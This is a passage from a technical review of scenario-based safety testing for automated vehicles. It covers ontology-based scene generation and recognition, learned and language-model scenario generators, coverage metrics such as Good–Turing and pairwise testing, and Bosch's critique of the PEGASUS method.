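Filters of this kind contain knowledge about traffic, often as exceptions scattered through a program. In their earlier work on the hard-shoulder vehicle, Bagschik and colleagues noticed that the assumption about which operating mode was allowed on which part of the hard shoulder was in the program but not in the database, so a safety engineer who examined the database would not have found it. An ontology puts such knowledge in one place, in a form that both people and computers can read.

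In an ontology, a class is a set of things, such as all vehicles or all bicycles. A relation connects two things, as "rides" connects a person to a bicycle. The ontology combines classes and relations into general statements. For example, *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) defines a bicyclist as a human who rides a bicycle, and a vulnerable road user as a bicyclist or a pedestrian. Rules add if-then statements about several things at once. Facts about a particular scene are kept separate from this general knowledge.

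A program called a reasoner applies the statements to the facts. From the facts that Anna is a human, object 7 is a bicycle and Anna rides object 7, it infers that Anna is a bicyclist and therefore a vulnerable road user, so nobody has to enter either conclusion. The reasoner can also check the general knowledge for contradictions, for instance by testing whether a scene can be set on a foggy night and have glare from the sun.

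Most databases treat anything not recorded in them as false, but an ontology treats it as unknown, so a search that finds no pedestrians does not establish that there are none. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of somebody in a carnival costume whom the car's perception software fails to detect. With an ontology, a query about whether the road is known to be clear will still return "no".

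### From road-building rules to 1,016 scenes

Earlier projects had mostly used ontologies to interpret what a car's sensors had detected. Bagschik and colleagues instead started with the general knowledge in an ontology and had a computer construct every set of facts that this knowledge allows. Each set describes a possible scene on a German motorway.

Much of the knowledge came from the official guidelines for building motorways, which specify the permitted layouts. The researchers added expert knowledge about how the parts depend on each other and took account of the tested system's purpose. A vehicle that works only on the hard shoulder does not need to be tested in scenes without one, but the researchers wanted engineers to record such a decision explicitly so that others could question it later. The finished ontology had 284 classes, 762 logical statements and 75 rules.

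The program begins with layers 1 and 2. A layout such as RQ 31 must have two lanes and a hard shoulder in each direction, and may have crash barriers, an embankment and various speed limits. The program generates every valid combination of these elements and then works out their order across the road. For example, if the hard shoulder is to the right of a lane, the reasoner infers that the lane is to the left of the hard shoulder.

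The program next adds the vehicles in layer 4. Each lane has a set number of positions, and the program tries every way of filling them, then discards duplicates. Swapping two cars creates a duplicate because cars are interchangeable at this level of description, but swapping a car and a lorry creates a new scene.

The rules then determine what each vehicle could do from its position, such as follow, approach, fall back or change lanes. A car may move to the left if there is a lane there with no car beside it or diagonally ahead. The program deletes manoeuvres that a traffic rule forbids, such as a lorry overtaking where this is banned. It can also delete scenes in which two cars move into the same space, or keep them if the tester wants dangerous situations. Finally, it adds one of several predefined weather conditions.

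For a three-lane motorway with three vehicles in good weather, this produced 1,016 scenes. If each lane had three positions, there are 84 ways to place three interchangeable cars, so each arrangement allowed about twelve combinations of manoeuvres on average. Keeping duplicates would have more than tripled the total.

In a separate run without vehicles, the program produced 652 road setups with two, three or four lanes and different traffic rules. If each setup allowed about a thousand scenes, there would be about 660,000 scenes in total, or 6.6 million with ten kinds of weather. These are only starting scenes, described in words, without speeds or distances. To turn one into a scenario, somebody still has to let the manoeuvres play out and choose the numerical values.

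A team can review 837 statements and rules, but not the 660,000 scenes generated from them. Bagschik and colleagues consider this the main advantage of the approach. A missing element is easier to notice in the general knowledge than in the resulting catalogue. The drawback is that a mistake in a single rule affects every scene the rule applies to.

Their example lane-change rule shows how this could happen. The rule requires the space diagonally ahead to be empty, so a car can never pull out behind a slower car already in the target lane. Weber and colleagues' catalogue of lane-change dangers treats this as a common case. A tester who used the rule unchanged would get a large set of scenes that never includes it.

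Bagschik and colleagues reported other faults themselves. The positions ignore vehicle size, so two motorcycles can never ride beside one long lorry. Positions exist only in lanes, which rules out a broken-down car on the hard shoulder. The program did not yet include layer 3, so its scenarios had no roadworks. Rain did not affect which manoeuvres the program allowed. Some real roads do not follow the guidelines exactly, and only recordings can reveal those.

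The ontology also contains no frequencies. A scene with three cars following each other counts once, as does a scene in which two of them are about to collide, however often each occurs in traffic. The method avoids the independence problem only because it does not estimate how common anything is. Bagschik and colleagues recommend using it alongside recordings, which can supply the frequencies and correct the rules.

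### An ontology that recognises danger in city traffic

The Automotive Urban Traffic Ontology (A.U.T.O.) by Westhofen and colleagues is used for the reverse task, identifying which dangerous circumstances are present in a recording. They built it for VVM, the successor project on city driving, and based its structure on the revised 6LM. Each layer has a small core with general classes, such as "lane", and separate files with the details. Further parts cover time, geometry, physics, communication and perception, because these concern several layers. The complete ontology consists of 26 files, which are free to use.

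It aims to find criticality phenomena, which are factors associated with greater danger, such as a hidden pedestrian. Experts had already described about 300 of these in ordinary language, and Westhofen and colleagues translated sixteen of them into logic.

One such phenomenon is a cyclist wrongly using a zebra crossing. In Germany, cyclists have the right of way there only if they get off and push. Under the rule for this phenomenon, the reasoner reports it if a cyclist is on the pavement in one scene and on the crossing in the next, and a driver is approaching on a path that crosses the cyclist's.

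Many phenomena are too vague to define exactly. There is no complete list of "misconduct", so the ontology includes only certain examples, such as driving at night without lights, and will miss other cases. It defines a "vulnerable road user with access to the road" as one less than four metres from a lane, which also includes people standing safely behind a fence. The method at least requires engineers to state whether each definition misses cases or includes too many.

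The amount of data is a problem for the reasoner. A busy junction may have 80 objects in layer 4 and 200 in layers 1 and 2. At three scenes per second, half a minute produces 25,200 entries and 635 million possible pairs. Westhofen and colleagues give over 250,000 entries, which seems to be ten times too high. They reduced the work by analysing the scenes one at a time, then joining them and keeping only the objects that matter for rules about time. Ordinary program code handles the geometry, such as whether a parked van blocks the view, because the logic cannot express it well.

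Westhofen and colleagues tried the system on sixteen short scenarios from inD, four from each of its four junctions. The scenarios lasted three minutes in total and involved 361 road users. The system reported 114,922 phenomena in 183 scenes, or 628 per scene. Westhofen and colleagues divide 628 by all 361 road users to get 1.74 each, but each scene contained fewer than half of them. Their figures for the individual junctions, which count only the road users present, add up to between 17 and 50 phenomena per road user per scene.

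With so many warnings, an engineer learns little from any single one. Between 76 and 95 per cent of them, depending on the junction, concerned hidden infrastructure, such as a lane marking covered by a car, which is normal in a city and seldom dangerous. Reports of hidden pedestrians were rarer and more informative. One junction had 1.33 of these per road user and scene and another had 0.29, which suggests that testers should look for such cases at the first.

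In one recording, a car had to brake hard because a pedestrian appeared from behind parked vehicles. The system correctly detected that the car and the pedestrian were hidden from each other, that the driver was passing parked vehicles, and that the distance then became small. It did not detect the hard braking, because the deceleration stayed just below the threshold of 4.61 m/s². Westhofen and colleagues acknowledge that any fixed threshold can miss cases that fall just below it.

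They also tested whether a car and a pedestrian are more likely to cross paths if one is hidden from the other at some point. Among 1,386 pairs of a car and a pedestrian, the paths crossed in only eight, and in seven of these one was hidden from the other at some point. But the same was true of more than 60 per cent of all pairs, so even with no connection, seven or more of the eight would include a hidden car or pedestrian about one time in eight. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The data are too few to show that being hidden predicts danger, although it very probably does.

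A comparison with measured criticality was more encouraging but covered only one encounter. Two road users came within 0.6 seconds of a collision, and the system detected that they had been hidden from each other beforehand. If this result holds more generally, an ontology could identify risky recordings before time-to-collision becomes unusual.

The A.U.T.O. ontology cannot create scenarios. Westhofen and colleagues considered having a computer construct an example for a given description, but left this out because it requires a differently designed ontology. They suggest that A.U.T.O. could be used to filter out implausible scenarios from other sources, but did not evaluate this use. An example would be checking whether a pedestrian moving at 40 km/h is consistent with the information about pedestrians in the ontology.

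### Learned generators and language models

A program can also learn from recordings how traffic behaves and then generate new, similar traffic. Schütt and colleagues describe a neural network that inserts vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists into a scene and chooses their sizes, directions and speeds. Another model predicts the paths of all the surrounding vehicles together, so that the paths are consistent with one another. Such models can learn how gap and speed are related without anyone specifying it, so they might solve the independence problem.

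Generators trained on recordings cannot learn a connection that the recordings do not contain. A generator trained only on highD has no examples of rain, and if rain is added to its output, the drivers still behave as they would in dry weather. According to the survey, most methods of this kind change only layer 4. The simulator MetaDrive is an exception that can change layers 1 to 4. It assembles new roads from building blocks and then fills them with objects and traffic.

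A realistic generator mostly produces harmless traffic, because most real traffic is harmless. Some methods therefore combine learning with a search for dangerous scenarios. One uses a model that compresses each recorded scenario into a few numbers and can turn those numbers back into traffic. The method varies the numbers until the vehicles come too close, and the result should still resemble the recorded traffic. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failures by changing a pedestrian's path and adding errors to the car's measurements. Looking for likely failures avoids some of the absurd cases that a search for maximum danger produces.

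Language models can contribute to all six layers because they work from descriptions in words. A model can turn a sentence about a van pulling out near roadworks in heavy rain into a scenario file with the road, temporary signs, vehicles and weather. This removes much of the work that Bagschik and colleagues put into classes and rules. But a language model doesn't guarantee that the signs suit the road. Its estimates of how common events are also come largely from text, and people write more about unusual events than ordinary ones. The two approaches could be combined, with a language model proposing scenes and a reasoner rejecting those that break a rule.

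Ramdhan and colleagues' method could also improve the recordings themselves by adding weather labels. Engineers could then count short gaps in the rain instead of multiplying two percentages. Small labelling errors would matter because dry recordings are much more common than rainy ones. In the example with 10,000 cut-ins, if the model recognised all the rainy ones but also labelled 2 per cent of the dry ones as rainy, the share of rainy cut-ins with a short gap would appear to be 7.5 per cent. The true share is 5 per cent, and assuming independence gives 20 per cent.

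## How can the coverage of a scenario set be measured?

Coverage is the share of a stated set, such as a list of scenario types, that has been recorded or tested. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) adopt two conditions that Alexander and colleagues set in 2015 for a useful measure in testing autonomous robots. The measure must be a percentage, and 100 per cent must be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven fails the first condition because there is no total to divide it by. The number of faults found also fails it because nobody knows how many faults exist.

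Engineers can measure a scenario database's coverage by the share of listed scenario types that appear in the data, the share of a type's parameter space that testers have tried, and how accurately the data determine the parameters' distributions. They measure the last as an error, which no finite amount of data reduces to zero. A database can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

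### Which listed types appear in the data?

The simplest measure divides the number of types found in the data by the number on the list. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) calls it scenario class coverage:

coverage = observed types / listed types

Bosch's Golfs, which recorded nothing behind them, could reach at most six of the nine challenger types, or 67 per cent.

In this formula, a type that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs ten thousand times. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp therefore set a minimum number of examples, n. They also combine the types with tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle changing lanes to the left", which can come from the description of the operational design domain:

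coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of types)

Here N is the number of recorded scenarios of a given type with a given tag, and the sum is over every combination of tag and type.

They tried this on highD, treating each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the subject vehicle and assuming that it could see 100 metres. Their software searched for ten types of scenario and found about 237,000 scenarios in total. With 18 tags, there were 180 combinations of type and tag, and each had at least ten examples, so coverage(10) was 100 per cent. If n is 100, nine combinations fall short, and the published counts give a coverage of 96.6 per cent. Despite this high average, some combinations have very little data. For example, the subject vehicle changed lanes in front of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moved to the right in only twelve scenarios. The score also doesn't reflect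 that highD contains only sunny weather, because none of the 18 tags concerned the weather.

De Gelder and colleagues also checked the reverse, whether the list accounts for everything in the data. At least one of the ten types was taking place about 75 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, there was no other vehicle, or none that fitted any of the descriptions. Adding the type "no vehicle ahead" would raise the figure to 100 per cent. But a list with the single entry "driving on a motorway" would also score 100 per cent, so a high score is easy to get with vague types.

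A measure that counts vehicles instead of moments is harder to satisfy in this way. The researchers calculated the share of vehicles near the subject vehicle that had a main role in some scenario. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, the share was 100 per cent within 10 metres but lower within 15. The vehicles without a main role were driving in front of the vehicle that the subject vehicle was following, mostly in traffic jams. Such a vehicle can start a causal chain in Weber and colleagues' framework, so a list that leaves it out may also leave out the cause of a danger.

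False detections raise both scores, because software that reported a cut-in at every moment would cover every moment. Schuldes and colleagues checked 150 randomly chosen scenarios out of the 59,253 in their database and found no errors. A sample of this size cannot rule out an error rate of up to 2 per cent, or about 1,200 wrong scenarios. The check also could not reveal scenarios that the software had missed.

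### How long does it take to see every type?

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, compare the search for scenario types to collecting football stickers. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem. If there are 100 equally likely types, the first scenario is always new. Once fifty types have appeared, only every second scenario is new, and once 99 have appeared, the last one takes another 100 scenarios on average. Adding up all the waiting times gives

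100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519

scenarios. The first fifty types take only 69 of them.

Real scenario types are not equally likely, and the rare ones determine how long it takes to find them all. A type with probability p is absent from n independent scenarios with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p, and to 1 per cent when n is about 4.6/p. A type that makes up one scenario in 10,000 therefore has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 scenarios.

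Hauer and colleagues ask when a carmaker can stop looking for new scenario types. They add a hypothetical undiscovered type to the known ones, choose its probability, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared. If the carmaker has collected more scenarios than the number of draws needed and found no new type, it can stop looking. They tried this on four distributions of types, three invented and one from American driving data. The table shows how many scenarios are needed for 99 per cent confidence for two of the invented distributions.

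| Probability of the undiscovered type | 4.6/p | With 45 fairly common known types | With 30 known types, half of them rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 4,594 | 62,250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 46,561 | 63,862 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 512,982 | 458,658 |

When the undiscovered type is much rarer than the others, the simulation should give almost the same result as the short formula. The figure of 512,982 is about 11 per cent too high, probably because of an error in the simulation, since the 45 known types are all common enough to appear much earlier. When some known types are rarer than the undiscovered one, as in the top right of the table, those known types determine the result.

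In the main example given by Hauer and colleagues, a carmaker has 50,000 scenarios of 45 types. This exceeds their threshold of 46,561 scenarios, so they conclude that, with 99 per cent probability, no undiscovered type has a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more. The calculation supports only a weaker conclusion, that if such a type existed, the data would contain it with 99 per cent probability. The carmaker would need about ten times as much data to exclude types with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

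A scenario type that accounts for one in 10,000 scenarios is also not very rare in traffic. The highD search found about five scenarios per kilometre, so at that rate the type would occur every 2,000 kilometres. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would meet it seven or eight times. For a type that occurs once in 100,000 kilometres, it would take 1.5 million scenarios, or 300,000 kilometres, to observe it at least once with 95 per cent confidence.

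Waiting for some rare events to appear in recordings makes no sense. *Common Methodology for Data-Driven Scenario-Based Safety Assurance in the HEADSTART Project* (Wagener, Weißensteiner et al., 2020) gives the example of a pedestrian on the motorway, which a system should be able to handle however unlikely it is. In this European project, experts or other methods add such scenarios to those from recordings.

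The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are independent, but successive scenarios from one drive share the same road, weather and traffic. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country will reveal few of the scenario types that occur in the mountains. The highD recordings contain 110,000 vehicles but cover only six stretches of motorway, so the effective sample size for anything that depends on the road is closer to six.

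### The chance that the next scenario is new

The sticker calculation requires somebody to choose the probability of the undiscovered type, and Hauer and colleagues admit that this is difficult. An older method avoids the choice. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022). It estimates the missing mass, which is the combined probability of all the types that have not yet appeared:

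P(next scenario is of a new type) ≈ f₁ / N

N is the number of scenarios collected, and f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once among them. If a database has 50,000 scenarios and five types occur only once, the estimate f₁/N is 5/50,000, or 1 in 10,000.

This is because a scenario removed at random from the database can be treated as the next one to arrive. It is new to the remaining collection only if it was the only example of its type, and the probability of picking such a scenario is f₁/N.

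The estimate covers all missing types combined. If a hundred types are missing, each with a probability of one in a million, together they make up 1 in 10,000 scenarios. Hauer and colleagues' test for a type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would not account for them, because each is too rare on its own.

The estimate is too uncertain to prove that the missing mass is tiny. *NOVA* (2026), a work on the limits of discovery by AI, gives error bounds of order 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors. For 50,000 scenarios, this is about 0.45 percentage points, 45 times the estimate in the example.

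The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide scenarios into types. Each of the ten types in the highD experiment had at least 819 examples, so the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of a new type is zero. If engineers divided the cut-ins by speed, gap, kind of vehicle and number of lanes, some combinations would occur only once, and the estimate would rise for the same recordings.

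A single example of a situation is often too little for training or testing a system. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good–Turing approach from situations that have never appeared to include those that have appeared fewer than a required number of times. It estimates the probability that a machine-learning system will meet a situation for which it has too little data.

Researchers can also plot the number of different types against the amount of data to see whether the curve flattens, which they call saturation. Hartjen, Philipp and colleagues, in *Classification of Driving Maneuvers in Urban Traffic for Parametrization of Test Scenarios*, describe how to detect manoeuvres in recordings of city driving. In a separate 2020 study of saturation, Hartjen and others proposed counting the different sequences of manoeuvres by an observed road user. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp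 object that this count cannot be expressed as a percentage because nobody knows how many sequences exist.

A flat curve can also be misleading. Suppose fifty equally common types make up 99.9 per cent of traffic, and fifty equally rare ones make up the remaining 0.1 per cent. After 500 scenarios, all the common types will almost certainly have appeared, and in six cases out of ten, none of the rare ones will have. In that case, the curve is flat at fifty types and the Good–Turing estimate is usually zero, even though half the types are missing. Finding them all takes about 225,000 scenarios on average.

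### Ten billion traffic jams

Even if the database contains every scenario type, testers have to choose values for each type's parameters. The obvious measure of coverage is the number of tested combinations divided by the number of possible ones. With ten values for each of ten parameters, the traffic jam has ten billion concrete scenarios. One simulator would take about 9,500 years to run them all at 30 seconds each. A million tests would take almost a year and cover 0.01 per cent of the combinations.

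That percentage depends on how many values the engineers choose for each parameter. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) avoids this for continuous quantities such as speed and distance. It multiplies the lengths of their ranges, and the number of options for each discrete parameter, to obtain the volume of the scenario space:

coverage = verified volume / total volume

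This share falls quickly as the number of parameters grows. If engineers verify 90 per cent of each of the ten ranges, they cover 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, of the volume. A simulation run tests a single point, which has no volume, so a tester needs some proof or assumption about the points around it to count any volume as covered.

Engineers could verify 99 per cent of the volume and still miss dangerous scenarios, such as those with the highest speeds and shortest gaps. The measure also does not account for exposure, so rare heavy rain counts as much as common light rain.

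### Testing every pair of values

Testers can save a lot of work by requiring only that every pair of values from different parameters occurs together in at least one test. Ten parameters with ten values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, for 4,500 in total. One test contains 45 of these combinations, so at least 100 tests are necessary. A standard mathematical construction covers all 4,500 with 121 tests, which take about an hour to simulate.

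The same idea works for combinations of three or more values. In general, t-wise coverage means that every combination of values of any t parameters occurs in at least one test.

| Combinations that must all occur | Minimum number of tests | Time at 30 seconds per test |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 10 | 5 minutes |
| Pairs | 100 | 50 minutes |
| Triples | 1,000 | 8 hours |
| Six values | 1 million | 11 months |
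| All ten values | 10 billion | 9,500 years |

Pairwise testing assumes that a combination of two parameter values is enough to trigger any fault. Suppose a system fails only when the speed is high, the jam ends close behind the sign and the rain is heavy. The pairwise tests will include every pair of these conditions, but not necessarily all three together. A hundred tests can cover at most 100 of the 1,000 combinations of these three parameters. Even six-wise testing can miss a fault that occurs only at a value between two of the ten chosen for a parameter.

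Researchers do not yet know how many conditions a fault in automated driving can depend on. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues examined fault reports from several other kinds of software and found no fault that needed more than six conditions. Engineers at Darmstadt later used this result to plan tests, but no comparable data existed for automated driving, so they did their calculations for a range of three to ten conditions.

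*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a minimum set of tests to cover pairs or triples of only those parameters that influence the result. It adds tests near the boundaries and allows engineers to use what they know about difficulty, for example that less grip never makes a manoeuvre easier. They can then assume that a system that passes on a slippery road also passes on a dry one. This works only if the system drives the same way on both roads. A car that slows down in the wet may pass there at 80 km/h but fail on a dry road at 130 km/h.

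### Searching for the border

Testers can also use earlier results to choose each test. Suppose they want to know, to within 10 centimetres, the shortest gap at which a system avoids a collision when another car cuts in. If they test the range from 2 to 50 metres in 10-centimetre steps, they need about 480 runs. If they instead test the middle of the range, keep the half that contains this gap and repeat, they need nine.

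Halving works only if a single border separates failures from passes. When there are many parameters, engineers instead train a statistical model on the results so far and use it to choose the next test. *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021) compares four kinds of model on four scenarios with 5 to 20 inputs and finds that this procedure can select tests efficiently. It also criticises the widespread practice of trusting the models' predictions without checking them. The models predict similar results for similar scenarios, so they are likely to miss the isolated failures that Mori and colleagues found in perception networks.

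Adaptive search finds faults faster but covers hardly any more of the space. It also has to start again when the software changes, because the border moves. Hauer and colleagues describe a test in which the system changes lanes into a gap between two cars. If a new version keeps larger distances, it may not attempt the lane change, so the same test would no longer cover lane changes.

Coverage should count the values that occurred during the test rather than the planned values. In Bi and colleagues' test of Apollo, a coverage table based on the plan would have included a 7-metre gap that never occurred.

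### Splitting up the driving system

Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, estimated how many scenarios would correspond to the billions of kilometres needed for a statistical proof. They estimated that only about a tenth of that number could be simulated in practice. They hoped to close the gap by combining scenario testing with other ways of saving effort.

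Functional decomposition divides the driving system into steps, such as detecting objects, classifying them, predicting their movements, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out, so that engineers can test each step separately. The position of the sun can affect detection and classification but not planning, so the planning tests can leave it out. A simpler part should also have simpler faults, so testing pairs of parameter values may be enough for it even when the whole system needs triples. Several similar scenarios can also share one set of perception tests.

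Amersbach and Winner calculated how many runs testers would save by testing a system's parts separately in nine scenarios, eight of them from PEGASUS. To include every combination of three values, testers would need 6.8 million runs with the complete system but only 50,000 with the separate parts. For combinations of ten values, the number falls from 670 trillion to 31 trillion. At 30 seconds per run, the 50,000 runs would take 17 days and the 31 trillion almost 30 million years. The method is therefore useful only if faults depend on few conditions.

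Amersbach and Winner lacked data and chose the parameters and the number of values themselves, so the savings are more informative than the totals. The method also depends on judging correctly which parameters affect which part, and on the assumption that parts which pass separately will work together, which they acknowledge is still unproven. That assumption would fail if, for example, the perception software reported a van half a second late and the planning software braked only just hard enough for a van reported on time. Each could pass its own test, but the car would hit the van.

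Functional decomposition also requires access to the inside of the system, which PEGASUS deliberately treated as a black box. A carmaker can use the method on its own product, but an outside tester may not be able to.

### How well do the data determine the distributions?

Coverage of types and values does not measure how often each value occurs. Wang, Liu and Zhao (2017) were among the first to ask how much recorded driving is enough to describe drivers' behaviour, and they used estimated probability distributions of the measurements. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, object that this method treats each moment separately, whereas scenario testing needs whole manoeuvres.

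Their own method describes every manoeuvre of one kind by a few parameters. It places a small bell curve on each recorded value and adds the curves up to estimate the distribution. The error of the estimate is

error(n) = E[ ∫ (f(x) − f̂(x; n))² dx ]

where f is the true distribution, f̂ is the estimate from n manoeuvres, and E is the average over all the samples one might have collected. Nobody knows the true distribution, so the researchers approximate the error from the data. They checked the approximation on invented distributions, for which they could calculate the true error. It followed the same trend but was always somewhat too high, so it may lead engineers to collect more data than necessary.

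They then applied it to 60 hours of driving by twenty people, which contained about 2,800 braking manoeuvres that did not end in a standstill. They described each manoeuvre by its average deceleration, reduction in speed and final speed. After rescaling these parameters to a common spread, they fitted a curve relating the error to the amount of data.

| Assumption | Fitted error | Manoeuvres needed for an error of 0.003 |
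|---|---|---|
| All three parameters may depend on each other | 0.019 × n^(−0.18) | about 28,000 |
| Deceleration is independent of the other two | 0.017 × n^(−0.26) | about 800 |

At the rate in these recordings, 800 manoeuvres take 17 hours of driving and 28,000 take 600 hours. The researchers already had enough data if deceleration is independent, but only a tenth of what they needed if it is not. In their experience, an error of 0.01 is good enough for studying ordinary driving, but unusual cases require about 0.001. Extending the curves to 0.001 gives roughly 50,000 manoeuvres if deceleration is independent and more than ten million if it is not. The larger figure would mean about thirty years of non-stop driving, but it is only a rough guess because it lies thousands of times beyond the data.

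Assuming independence always makes the measured error smaller, even when the assumption is false. The assumption was reasonable here because deceleration was only weakly related to the other parameters. For rain and short gaps, however, it would produce a small measured error even though the estimated distribution was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that a false assumption distorts the result, and their measure does not include this distortion.

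A small error also doesn't mean that the estimate is accurate for rare values, because the formula squares the differences and common values contribute most of the total. If the true density of very hard braking is 0.0001 and the estimate is 0.0002, the estimate is double the true value, but the difference adds almost nothing to the total. An engineer who cares mainly about hard braking would have to check that part of the distribution separately.

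The 2019 study deals only with single manoeuvres such as braking. De Gelder and colleagues deferred whole scenarios, which combine several manoeuvres and need more parameters. They also left open how to tell whether any scenario types are missing, a problem they compare to estimating the number of unseen species.

### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Newer measures often combine several kinds of coverage in one score. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates methods for generating scenarios with an "ODD Coverage Score". The score is the average of six ratings between 0.1 and 1, multiplied by 100. The ratings concern road types, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, road layout complexity, interaction complexity, how well users can control the scenarios, and regional differences in traffic rules.

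All six ratings have equal weight, so the overall score can hide a serious gap. A method with the lowest rating for pedestrians and the highest for everything else would score 85 out of 100. This might be acceptable for a motorway system but not for a city taxi. The score also measures what a method can generate, not what a particular set of tests contains.

*WM-Cov* (2026) measures the tests themselves, in simulators that use a trained model to predict how a traffic scene develops. It sorts each simulated run by six features: the operating conditions, the interaction between road users, the kind of risk, the behaviour, the kind of failure, and whether the run is valid as evidence. For each feature, it calculates the share of permitted categories that occurred. It then combines these shares with the coverage of selected pairs of features:

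coverage = α × (weighted average for single features) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

The choice of α, a number between 0 and 1, can change the score considerably. Suppose the only features are weather (dry or rain) and gap (short or long), and testers run a short gap in the dry and a long one in the rain. These tests cover all four categories but only two of the four possible pairs, leaving out a short gap in the rain and a long one in the dry. The same tests score 75 per cent with α at 0.5 and 95 per cent with α at 0.9.

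*WM-Cov* classifies runs by what happened in them, so a cut-in that became harmless does not count as a dangerous one. But if the classes include every kind of failure, a test set reaches full coverage only when the system has failed in every way. The same tests would therefore get a lower score with a very safe system than with a less safe one.

Other recent work concerns how to describe the set that testers want to cover. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD is too complex for tree-like classifications and notes the growing use of ontologies. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. Nobody can count all possible hazards, so any coverage percentage has to be a share of a list that somebody has written.

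## Can a layered ontology show that no relevant scenario is missing?

Testers can cover every scenario on a list and still miss a danger that nobody put on it. A list is complete if it has no such gaps. Pütz and colleagues wrote that the approval process "strongly depends on the verification of completeness", so the PEGASUS database also needed a way to show that the tests cover all relevant scenarios.

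They did not write the argument out. Pieced together from the parts of the method, it has five premises:

1. The six layers and their ontology have a name for everything relevant.
2. The scenario types exhaust what can happen.
3. The distributions of speeds, gaps and other quantities match real traffic.
4. One tested scenario can stand for its whole class.
5. Criticality measures pick out the dangerous cases.

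If all five are true, a car that passes the tests can handle every kind of danger it will meet. But a car with a dangerous fault may pass if any of them is false, and its results will look just like those of a safe car.

### Bosch's search for weaknesses

The best evidence on these premises comes from inside the project, because Bosch had the task of looking for the method's limits. Speh and colleagues first had to clarify that the project's safety argument only gives reasons to believe that the method is suitable for judging a car. Some partners had thought it was meant to show that a tested car is safe.

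Each step of the method works only if certain assumptions hold. Speh and colleagues listed these assumptions, rated every step by three criteria, and then traced how the weaknesses affect the safety argument.

Assumption coverage is the degree to which a step can serve its purpose under the assumptions of the whole procedure. For instance, PEGASUS used accident databases and assumed that investigators had recorded how each crash developed and that engineers could rebuild it as a scenario. The more often both assumptions hold, the more useful the resulting tests are.

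Unused evidence is evidence the method could have produced but nobody collected, perhaps because a filter removed a cut-in scenario that the car would have failed.

An argument is unfounded if it relies on a test result that does not support it. Suppose a van pulled out from behind a lorry and a human driver hit it. If engineers leave out the lorry when they recreate the crash as a test, the van is visible throughout and the ADS passes an easier test. They then credit the ADS with avoiding a crash that a human could not.

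PEGASUS aimed to support three claims: that the car avoids crashes that human drivers have, copes with what they cope with, and does not cause new kinds of crash. The table shows Bosch's ratings for the first claim, which uses all eight steps, and the remedies Speh and colleagues suggest for unfounded arguments.

| Step | What it does | Possible weakness | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Collects accidents, recordings, rules and suspected risks | Unused evidence, unfounded arguments | Keep observing traffic, and use an ontology to find duplicates |
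| Ontology | Describes how things relate and derives new scenarios | Unused evidence, unfounded arguments | Check the relations against knowledge of the system |
| Criticality | Separates critical from uncritical situations | Unused evidence, unfounded arguments | Note each measure's assumptions and exclude scenarios that do not fit them |
| Association | Identifies which functions of the ADS a scenario calls on | Unused evidence, unfounded arguments | Analyse chains of effects where functions combine |
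| Relation | Turns rules and suspected risks into scenarios | Unused evidence, unfounded arguments | Try the scenario on a system known to have the risk |
| Selection | Picks scenarios to stand for their classes | Unused evidence | Use the rejected scenarios as variations |
| Variation | Changes the selected scenarios | Unfounded arguments | Check during evaluation which claim the result really supports |
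| Evaluation | Links test results to safety goals | Unused evidence, unfounded arguments | None given |

Speh and colleagues' account implies that all eight steps can lead to unfounded arguments. Their table lists selection as the only exception, because it picks scenarios without changing them. But on the next page they write that selection leads to unfounded arguments if the chosen scenario doesn't represent the rejected ones. The remedy for variation also depends on evaluation, which can itself lead to unfounded arguments and has no remedy.

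Speh and colleagues are less concerned about unused evidence. They would let manufacturers use the method and learn from experience, because missing evidence only makes the safety case weaker than it could be. This is too generous, because if the car would have failed the missing test, the safety case looks better than it should. They call this a critical case elsewhere in the report.

The other two claims have fewer marks against them, but this is partly because some steps cannot contribute to them. For example, an ontology cannot help with the comparison to human drivers. Once engineers change a recorded scenario, nobody knows how well a human would have handled the new version.

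Speh and colleagues found the method coherent overall, but concluded that it will underestimate risks and systematically accept unsafe systems if engineers fail to find and resolve the doubts about its individual steps.

### A name for everything

The premise about vocabulary is easier to defend than it looks, because nobody has to list every object. A general class such as "obstacle on the road" covers a ladder even if nobody thought of ladders. Speh and colleagues recommend ontologies because they let engineers apply known interactions to situations that nobody has observed. Testing those situations then strengthens the evidence.

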